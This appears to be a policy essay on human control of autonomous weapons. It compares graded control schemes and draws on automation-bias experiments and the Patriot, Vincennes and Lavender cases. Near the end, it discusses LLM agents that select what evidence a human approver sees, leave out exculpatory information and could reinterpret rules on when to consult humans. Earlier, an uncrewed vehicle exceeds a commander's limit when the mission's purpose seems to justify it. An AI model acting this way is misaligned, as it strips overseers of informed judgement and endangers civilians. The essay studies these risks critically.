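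Deveraux describes a future minefield of loitering munitions that circle above an area. Certified operators at the headquarters would help to plan it, and a published order would authorise it. The staff would set its boundaries and could restrict its targets to armoured or tracked vehicles. Unlike an ordinary minefield, it could be switched off to let friendly or neutral traffic through. Operators would watch it when possible, but it could keep operating without them if communications were poor or they were too busy.

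In another version, the munitions watch a road that the enemy needs for fuel and ammunition. They might attack if they detect a bulk fuel vehicle or at least three vehicles together, perhaps only during certain hours. Suppose three trucks carrying food aid drive along this road. They meet the rule's criteria, so the munitions destroy them. The staff should have known that civilian trucks travel together too, and the commander signed the order, so it is clear who must explain the strike. The rule also fits poorly with Deveraux's own suggestion that policy might prohibit attacks on easily confused wheeled vehicles.

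But an investigation can begin only if someone finds out about the trucks. Deveraux acknowledges that such a minefield could carry out strikes without any human being aware of them, and therefore recommends reconnaissance afterwards and a digital system to account for every munition. If an operator had needed to approve the strike, at least one person would have known about it.

### Command instead of control

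In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the standard of meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take meaningful human control to mean direct supervision with the power to intervene. They object that supervision often needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows down machines whose main advantage is speed. Their alternative is based on mission command, a philosophy used by many Western armies. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates, in this case machines, work out how to achieve that purpose.

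Their example is a medical evacuation. Aircraft cannot reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks one that offers some cover. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then it meets a fallen tree, and a detour would add 7%. Its message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when it is already on its way.

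Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success, because the purpose was to save the soldier. On a one-hour journey, the vehicle would have exceeded its limit by only 72 seconds, or 2% of the hour. A weapon with the same freedom might leave its search area to follow a tank into a village. The commander chose the area partly to know what might be hit, and loses that knowledge if the weapon is allowed to exceed that limit when the mission's purpose appears to justify it. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon in this position to break off or seek further input.

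A commander can also demand an explanation from a human subordinate who exceeds orders and punish the subordinate if the explanation is poor, but a machine cannot bear consequences. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human responsibility always exists, and they rely on the whole military unit to ensure accountability. This meets the accountability requirement only if someone in the unit can be singled out to answer for the engagement.

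They would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they think may be impossible. Devitt, who introduced the term in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), relied more on prediction. Devitt proposed that commanders specify beforehand which actions a weapon may take in a range of situations, much as patients can write an advance care directive to settle which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

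### When nobody could have foreseen the strike

All these proposals assume that people exercise enough control or judgement by designing a weapon, giving it a task and launching it. Deveraux goes furthest, arguing that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon should define the loop to include every consideration about a weapon's design and use, so that no weapon could be outside human control. This makes the claim true by definition, but it would then hold for reckless commanders as well as careful ones.

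It is more useful to ask what the people responsible could have foreseen, even if they could not foresee each strike. A force that launches 1,000 drones and accepts one mistaken strike in 200 expects five mistakes without knowing where they will occur, much as an artillery commander expects some shells to land wide. If snow makes tractors look more like tanks and the true rate is one in 20, the expected number of mistakes is 50, which is 45 more than anyone accepted.

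If the testers never tried the software in snow, or the commander never asked whether they had, somebody was careless. This case fits well with Filler's view that nobody may use a weapon they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it, and that those who authorise it anyway are culpable. The wrong was committed at launch, regardless of which tractors the drones later hit.

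But even if the testers tried the software in snow and the commander studied the results, the software may still fail for a reason no reasonable person would have considered. *War Torts*, a law journal article, describes the hard case as one in which a weapon commits a serious violation although no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) warns that nobody may then meet the threshold for criminal liability. The paper also cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that more complex weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably.

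The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates, does not easily solve this problem. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the doctrine will have to change. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both the doctrine and the rules on accessories to a crime.

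Work's simpler answer is that humans must take responsibility for significant uncertainty about what a weapon will do. A commander could accept this responsibility before launch, much as a quarry owner may have to pay for blast damage however careful the blasting was. Someone would then have to explain the strike and bear the consequences, which would meet the accountability requirement. But this means giving up the claim that the commander controlled what happened.

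Approval has an advantage here, because an operator who sees a tractor on the screen can refuse the strike without having predicted that the software would fail in snow. Without approval, the force depends on noticing the problem after the first few strikes. According to Work, commanders must act once they have evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and from then on they can no longer call its mistakes unforeseeable. If the strikes go unobserved, as Deveraux expects some will, that evidence may come only after all fifty strikes.

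A commander can also choose a place where even an unforeseen mistake would do little harm. Work considered the risk from the CAPTOR mine extremely low because there were no civilian objects underwater and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. The mine could have misidentified many underwater sounds without endangering a civilian, although a failure to ignore surface ships would have been far more serious. A commander who sends drones over a valley where farmers drive tractors lacks that protection and depends on the software behaving as it did in the tests.

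## The case for setting the number of human decisions by circumstances

Supporters of the graded requirement want more human decisions for a drone that looks for tanks among farmers' tractors than for a mine that waits for submarines in deep water, because the drone's mistakes are more likely to kill civilians. They expect any single rule for all weapons to be too lax for some and too strict for others.

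Amoroso and Tamburrini belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro and Noel Sharkey helped to found. Their paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticises both lax rules and uniformly strict ones. Their example of a lax rule is the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while they plan an attack. That may work if the planners know exactly where the target is, but civilians may move into an area while a drone loiters there in search of targets. A rule that required the same close control over every weapon could ban Israel's Iron Dome, which destroys incoming rockets and whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes.

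Circumstances can also change within one flight. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that an attack drone may cross an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in one sortie. If its settings must be safe enough for the village, it loses most of the benefit of autonomy when it flies over the empty territory.

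These are good reasons to vary the amount of human control, but they don't show how much is enough. In 2018 the United States also rejected a "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", while Amoroso and Tamburrini use almost the same phrase to argue for a treaty that would prohibit full autonomy. The disagreement is over how circumstances should determine the number of human decisions. An example helps to compare four ways of setting that number.

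Suppose ten enemy supply trucks will travel along a twenty-kilometre road tonight. The middle two kilometres run through a village and the rest through open country. The enemy has closed the open stretches to civilian traffic, though some drivers may ignore the order. A commander has ten drones, each of which can circle for forty minutes and strike once. Their software has learned from photographs to recognise military trucks. When the drones arrive, seven trucks are in open country and three have stopped among the houses. The enemy may jam the radio link at any moment.

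### Strict rules with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three roles that humans must play in any attack:

- As a fail-safe, they must prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm.
- For accountability, they must be involved in a way that allows a court to hold someone responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- As moral agents, they must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

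The scheme then applies if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works. For example, it covers whether the weapon is attacking or defending, whether the target has people inside, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm. The "then" part prescribes one of five levels of human control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from Sharkey's.

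Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a human must by default choose the targets, either unaided or from a list that a program offers. States may allow less control only if they agree internationally on an exception for a particular type of weapon and use. A human might merely approve a program's choice of target if planners had already selected that target, or if the attack took place somewhere like the open sea and a human confirmed that no civilians were there. For weapons that defend an occupied site or vehicle, such as the Phalanx gun, a human might only need to supervise and be able to veto. The proposal allows no exception for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

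The convoy falls under the default because the mission is an attack, there are drivers in the trucks and residents in the village, and the drones loiter and rely on learned software. If each truck counts as a separate target, humans must make ten choices. If states agreed on an exception for the open stretches, an operator could approve the program's targets there instead of choosing them, but would still make ten decisions. The scheme therefore varies the quality of the human decision more than the number. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can choose a truck, so no drone may strike.

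A weapon can strike without a human decision for each target only if it is defensive. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, doubts that states could agree on what counts as defence. Cook imagines a system that detects a missile launch and fires at the launcher in enemy territory instead of at the missile. Its owner would call this defence, but the enemy would probably call it an attack.

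### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports on a joint project of the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. At a workshop in 2019, experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of controls suited every attack, so the report provides a method for choosing the right one in each case.

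The method asks who is in control, what they control, when and how. The people in control are those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack. They must control the consequences of using the weapon as well as the machine itself. They must do this at the time of use, because the report does not accept decisions made during design as a substitute for judgement about a specific attack. They can do it by combining three kinds of control:

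- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, area, operating time and effects, or make it switch itself off.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians away, for example with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones.
- Supervision allows people to watch the weapon and intervene.

If one kind of control is weak, the others must be stronger. The combination is sufficient if users can be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects and the use of force still reflects their judgement and intent.

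Limits on the weapon achieve less against the convoy than they would against tanks, because civilians also drive trucks. The closure of the open road helps, but the enemy enforces it, and the commander cannot keep villagers out of their village. Supervision has to make up for this. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching. The commander would therefore make one decision to activate the drones, and operators would watch the whole search, with ten opportunities to veto a strike. The scheme leaves open whether they must also approve each strike near the houses. They must also plan for jamming, perhaps by making the drones leave the village automatically if the link fails.

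Supervision on this scale may take many people. The report cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke in which operating robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. A commander who cannot spare them would have to send fewer drones or accept tighter limits on what the drones may attack.

### A test of time, geography and discernment

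Cook's scheme is for the lawyers and policymakers who review a weapon during development and before deployment. They would assess three factors:

- Time is the longest period that could pass between the moment when humans can no longer abort or divert the weapon and its last chance to strike.
- Geography includes both the size of the area and what is in it, so a large area of open sea may score better than a few city blocks.
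- Discernment is the weapon's ability to tell targets apart and take account of the circumstances before it strikes.

The reviewers consider the factors together. A weapon that does badly on one or two must do very well on the rest to be under meaningful human control.

Cook applies this test to three systems. An anti-personnel landmine can wait for decades and cannot tell a soldier from a child or a goat. It is likely to fail the test unless the army lays it where there are no civilians and removes it before any arrive. The AMRAAM does well because it flies for only a few minutes, has a range of about 100 kilometres and pursues an aircraft that the pilot has designated. ACTUV falls between the two. The American defence research agency DARPA planned this vessel to hunt submarines for up to ninety days without human contact. Cook suggests that ACTUV would do better if it had to check in regularly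 with an operator, patrol a smaller area or attack a narrower set of targets. Regular check-ins would add guidance points, and the other changes would reduce the need for them.

The convoy mission would probably fail review as it stands. If the enemy jammed the link at the start, a drone could strike forty minutes after anyone was last able to stop it. The area includes a village, and software that recognises a truck may not detect the children beside it. The reviewers might accept the mission if the drones had to check in every ten minutes and break off when they could not. Humans would then make four decisions, at launch and after ten, twenty and thirty minutes, regardless of the number of trucks in the convoy.

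A weakness of the time factor is that it measures whether a human could abort the attack, not whether anyone is paying attention. The drones get a perfect score as long as the link works, even if the operator has fallen asleep. Cook also gives no weights for the factors. Suppose reviewers marked each factor out of ten and required a total of fifteen. One reviewer might give the convoy mission six for time, three for geography and six for discernment, which just passes. Another might agree on time and discernment but give the village two for geography, and the mission would fail.

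### Ceilings loaded before launch

Carey wants commanders to make most of their decisions before the weapon takes off. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each system carries a certified rating for how well it can carry out a given program, meaning a set of permitted targets, rules for attacking them and a level of autonomy.
2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells, classifies the risk in each and sets a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited period.
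3. The staff load the cells and times into the drone before launch.
4. In flight, the drone checks its position and clock against the map and switches to the permitted program. If the period ends, it drops to its most restrictive mode.

In a low-risk cell, which contains no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated drone may attack without approval. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating may do so, and any other needs direct human control. The drone does not need a radio link to follow these rules, because it can track its own position and the time. Its position estimate drifts without satellite signals, so Carey would not certify it to act alone in a cell where that estimate might be too inaccurate.

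For the convoy, the commander draws one cell for the village and one for the open road on each side of it. The drones may attack by themselves on the open road for forty minutes but need approval in the village. The commander makes three decisions about cells, and an operator must make three more, one for each truck in the village. The other seven strikes need no approval. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot approve the strikes in the village, so the three trucks there survive.

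This procedure leaves a record, because every boundary on the map has an author, a rating, a time stamp and an expiry. Suppose one of the seven trucks on the open road belonged to a farmer who ignored the closure. Investigators can find out who classified that stretch as free of civilians and ask whether that was correct at the time, whether the drone was rated honestly, and whether military need justified the ceiling. Carey thinks these questions are easier to answer than questions about an operator who approved a machine's target within seconds. Even if every answer is satisfactory, the record identifies who must explain the farmer's death, though it doesn't identify anyone to blame for it.

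Carey acknowledges that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and keeping them correct as the battle moves. Certification will never be perfect, and commanders will still have to trade civilian risk against military effectiveness. Jamming, the main reason to load a map in advance, also prevents the commander from correcting it. If villagers flee along the open road ten minutes after launch, the drones will treat the road as empty for up to thirty minutes more. Shorter periods would reduce this danger, but the commander would have to make more decisions or get less use from each drone.

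Carey also expects AI to become better than humans at classifying cells, and welcomes machine-drafted maps as long as humans decide whether to use them. A tired officer might accept a draft of 300 cells with as little thought as an operator gives to a target on a screen. Carey replies that a force can make the cells large enough for a human to review them properly, which it cannot do with individual strikes. However, larger cells are more likely to put a farmhouse and an empty field under the same ceiling.

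### Comparing the guidance points

| Scheme | Who sets the grade | Decisions before launch | Decisions during the search | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | States, by agreement | Send the drones | Choose each of the ten trucks | No drone may strike |
| Combined limits | The people who plan and carry out the attack | Set the limits and activate the drones | Supervise throughout, with ten chances to veto | The drones follow a fail-safe, such as leaving the village |
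| Time, geography and discernment | Legal and policy reviewers | Approve the launch | Check in three times | The drones break off at the next check-in |
| Ceilings on a map | The commander | Set ceilings for three cells | Approve three strikes in the village | The drones attack only on the open road |

The check-ins and the fail-safe are only examples of what these schemes might require, but the table shows that each scheme bases the number of human decisions on something different. With twenty trucks, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require twenty choices, while Cook's reviewers might still be satisfied with three check-ins. If the drones circled for eighty minutes, there would be seven check-ins instead of three. Carey's total would depend on how many trucks stopped in the village. Two people could therefore agree that control should depend on the circumstances and still disagree about most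 of the strikes on this convoy.

These writers disagree most about whether more accurate machines would need less human control. If drones proved very good at telling military trucks from civilian ones, Carey would let them attack in the village without approval. Cook's reviewers might too, because high discernment can make up for a poor score on geography. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to choose the trucks, because they think no machine, however accurate, can fill the role of moral agent.

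### Whether flexible standards bend under pressure

Critics of graded schemes expect armed forces to loosen the grades when they are losing. Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, supports graded control, with stricter requirements for more autonomous weapons, but recounts history relevant to this concern in *Navigating the Minefield*. At the start of the First World War, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and a British blockade was crippling Germany, so in February 1915 Germany began to sink ships without warning. Treaties restored the old rules after the war, but the United States, which had supported them, abandoned them against Japan in the Second World War.

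Bell concludes that vague principles cannot restrain a new weapon. But the duty to stop a ship and protect its crew was quite specific, and both countries dropped it. The example is at least as worrying for a rule requiring human approval of every strike, because a drone operator who has to keep a link open faces pressure similar to that on a submarine captain who had to surface.

Bell's account of American drone strikes fits the objection better. For strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration required high-level approval and "near certainty" that the strike would not harm civilians. The Trump administration later relaxed some of these limits, which it could do without breaking a treaty.

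Landmines are probably the best historical evidence against grading rules by circumstances. A 1980 international convention regulated how armies could use mines but did not ban them, and Bell judges these efforts largely insufficient. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. By Bell's count, 164 countries adopted it, and they destroyed millions of mines. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the clear rule did not bind some of the most powerful armies.

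Bell's remedy is to define the permitted uses precisely, make the limits verifiable and have states disclose their programmes. The scheme includes a strong presumption against fully autonomous weapons, but allows limited autonomy when communications fail, if commanders have vetted the situation beforehand and set strict limits on area and time. In a war with constant jamming, this exception could apply to most flights.

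Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a stronger safeguard, because neither a commander nor a government can create an exception alone. But their default would outlaw even the Phalanx gun until states agreed to allow it. Countries that rely on such guns would be unlikely to join the treaty unless it already contained the exceptions they wanted, and they would press for generous ones.

Cook admits that a balancing test leaves a large grey area that states would probably exploit, but replies that the principle of proportionality is just as vague and that lawyers and judges apply such tests in many fields. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could use a balancing test. It is less reassuring about whether the test would hold up under pressure, because a commander can also stretch proportionality.

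### Who grades the situation

In Carey's scheme, the commander who wants to destroy the convoy also classifies the road, and a low-risk classification makes the mission easier. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* predicts that the authority commanders give to autonomous systems will depend heavily on "their risk calculations". It also says commanders would accept responsibility for these systems because their forces will need the systems to survive and win. The villagers are exposed to the risk of a mistake but have no say in these calculations. Even if the commander is honest, a hurried staff officer may treat a report that nobody has seen any civilians as proof that there are none.

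Misclassifying a cell can also do more damage than wrongly approving a single strike, because the error affects every engagement in the cell. If the commander classified the village as open country, the three human approvals there would no longer be required. If the same map were used for twenty similar missions, that would remove sixty approvals.

Supporters of grading can reply that operators who approve individual targets are not neutral either, since they belong to the same force, want to win the same battle and may face pressure from the same commander. This fairly answers the claim that individual approval removes the conflict of interest. But an operator who looks at the truck may see something that the officer who classified the road did not know.

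A more direct answer is to have someone else do the grading. Amoroso and Tamburrini leave exceptions to states, and Cook relies on reviewers who are not trying to stop a particular convoy. Carey's scheme could work similarly if a higher headquarters set the ceiling for the village and the local commander could lower it but not raise it. The headquarters would still want to win the war, but it would have less at stake in any one attack.

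The record could help too, if it included the evidence for each classification as well as who made it. Investigators could then see why someone thought the road was empty. They could also check the classifications against the drones' camera recordings. Suppose officers classified 100 cells as free of civilians and the recordings showed civilians in twelve of them. The force would know that the officers had been wrong at least 12% of the time, and it could require approval for attacks in such cells until the officers improved.

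## Whether approving each engagement amounts to human judgement

In Carey's scheme for the convoy, an operator must approve the three strikes in the village. This protects the villagers only if the operator can tell when the software is wrong. To do that, an approver needs:

- information that does not come from the system that proposed the target;
- time to weigh it;
- attention to this particular target;
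- an understanding of when the system tends to fail;
- freedom to refuse.

Human approval is a better check on the software when the operator has independent information. Suppose again that the software makes one mistaken strike in 200, and that an operator with separate evidence overlooks one mistake in ten. The rate of mistaken strikes falls to 1/200 × 1/10 = 1/2,000, so 1,000 drones would make an average of 0.5 instead of five. But if the operator sees only the image that the software misjudged, they may misjudge it too. In the worst case the operator overlooks every mistake, and the expected number stays at five even though a human approved all 1,000 strikes.

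### What the experiments found

An early experiment concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that operators could redirect it in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students which missile to send to a newly discovered target. After about an hour and a half of training, the students worked through two scenarios on paper, one with only a table of the available missiles and one where symbols in the table also showed the computer's ranking of the three possible choices. For half of the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because of an intelligence report that it could not take into account.

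The ranking made the students faster whether or not it was right. They gave more wrong answers when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This does not show that they would have done better without a ranking, and overall their accuracy with and without one did not differ significantly. Cummings and Guerlain cite better evidence on that point from a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

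*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that students and online volunteers deferred far more in two simulations of drone strikes. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants weren't told this. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

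| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked, so a shortage of time does not explain the result. They had nothing to check the robot's opinion against. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and deferring to it would have been sensible if that had been true. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they are unsure and have no independent evidence. They are weaker evidence of how trained operators with several sources would behave, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

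Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Kahn had already tested a task closer to target identification in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it, and those with slightly more relied on it too much, but that over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced.

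*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will command soldiers. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

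The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. The amount of testing made almost no difference to the public. This is some evidence that military education improves people's judgement when they approve attacks, although the cadets were volunteers, the public had answered three years earlier, and neither group was in combat.

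The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In about 45% of trials in both groups, the AI was right and the respondent did not switch answers. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so respondents kept their first answer after roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. This is hard to interpret because some of them may already have had the right answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

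People may also defer to a computer less on moral questions than on what an image shows. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people do not always notice what has influenced them, so their reports are weaker evidence than their choices.

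Automation bias may get worse as systems become more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera concluded that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 199 correct proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

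On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, apparently flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer an electronic challenge, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and the Patriot crew fired.

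The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The electronic challenge should have given them independent evidence, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second type of challenge. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one more sign that the aircraft was hostile.

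The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little about false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement.

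The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, pointed out that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy missiles in thirty days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile just once in 10,000 sorties, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew cannot judge how far to trust an alarm without knowing how rare real missiles are.

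After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human decision by putting the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found an American F/A-18, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot.

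The order to make the launchers ready was a guidance point where a human made the decision. But the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would release a missile. A record of the engagement could show human authorisation even though nobody had judged that there was a missile to shoot down.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned about such problems in 1992. In 2004, a general asked the laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traced the failures to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the operators' training. The Army assigned inexperienced people to key positions and drilled them in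 routines. Hawley later concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Noel Sharkey's objection to weapons that attack unless someone vetoes them applies better to the loss of the F/A-18 than to the loss of the Tornado. According to the British summary, the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to engage and launched the missile themselves. The loss of the Tornado is therefore also evidence against the idea that people judge well as long as the weapon waits for their approval.

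### When people misread accurate data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own judgement.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes an error closer to misreading data than to refusing advice. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had been fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, which shaped how they interpreted what they saw.

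The Patriot crew trusted wrong data, while the *Vincennes* crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct data. More scepticism about the machine might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. Someone with enough time and distance from the fight could have helped by comparing the crew's belief with the altitude on the display. A rule that a human must approve the shot does not ensure that such a person is present, and humans did approve the shot on the *Vincennes*.

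### Reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

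Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of what officers saw and how long they spent on each target. Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm a target that analysts had studied for a week, but not to review a name straight from the software.

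If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the choice of a confidence level, which affected everyone on the list. If commanders accept software that is correct for 90% of the people it marks, they should expect 100 mistakes among 1,000 people marked. An officer who approves the names one by one can reduce that number only by finding evidence that the software missed or misread.

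### Agents that decide what the approver sees

Until recently, most writers on approval assumed that the machine proposed a target and the human examined it. Newer systems may do much of the work that comes before the proposal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models. These agents can plan a task, choose their own tools and revise the plan as they go. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice already has such an agent at its centre, but expects militaries to increasingly use such agents to combine intelligence from many sources.

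In one example, a commander tells the agent in ordinary language that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find the right one. The agent compares all the available sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer. An older system would have needed someone to program that goal beforehand.

Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents useful also take judgement away from people:

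- **Initiative:** the agent decides when it needs more evidence and when to consult a human.
- **Interpretation:** it decides what ambiguous or conflicting reports mean.
- **Pursuit of goals:** it breaks the commander's intention into smaller tasks and changes their order as the situation changes.
- **Memory:** it judges new information in the light of earlier events that the operator may not know about.

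According to this argument, human judgement counts only if it is part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. The choice and interpretation of intelligence largely explain why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent chooses and interprets the intelligence, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation, even if a person gives the final approval.

To defend this conclusion, Davidovic imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the mistake. Similarly, an agent might show the operator over the village a truck that matches a military model but leave out an intercepted message about a food delivery. The operator would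 approve the strike on reasonable grounds but know too little to judge it.

The analogy is persuasive when the approver sees only a selection of the evidence. A commander who could open the original reports and had time to read them would be in a much better position than the prosecutor. But commanders have always depended on analysts to decide what to pass on, and few people would conclude that these commanders exercise no judgement. Davidovic's argument therefore depends on some difference between an agent and a staff of analysts. One difference is that other humans chose the evidence in the traditional case, so human judgement still explains the strike. Another is that a commander can ask an analyst why a report was left out and usually get a useful answer, while an agent's account of its own choices may not reveal what actually produced them.

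An agent that interprets the rule on when to consult a human can in effect move or remove a guidance point. Engineers could prevent this by fitting the weapon with a lock that no language model controls, and Davidovic recommends safeguards that such models do not interpret. The lock would guarantee that a human approves the strike, but that person would still not see any evidence the agent had left out.

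Davidovic doubts that a ban on these agents is realistic and wants governments to stop relying on human approval as their main safeguard. She wants them to put more effort into testing and automatic limits, and to decide how far removed from the result human judgement is allowed to be. A supporter of the authorisation requirement could accept her criticism of human approval but conclude that agents should not select the evidence for a lethal decision.

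### Whether better approval would answer the criticism

Most of these failures can be fixed without removing the human operator. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is over-reliance on machines, not autonomy itself. If that is right, a force that finds its operators approving everything should change how they work before concluding that approval is useless.

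After 2003 the Army trained Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise with incidents like the two shootdowns. The West Point results suggest that such training can help. But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, which still fell short of what research recommends for such a complex job. Hawley also doubts that any training can make people reliable at watching a machine for long periods when almost nothing happens.

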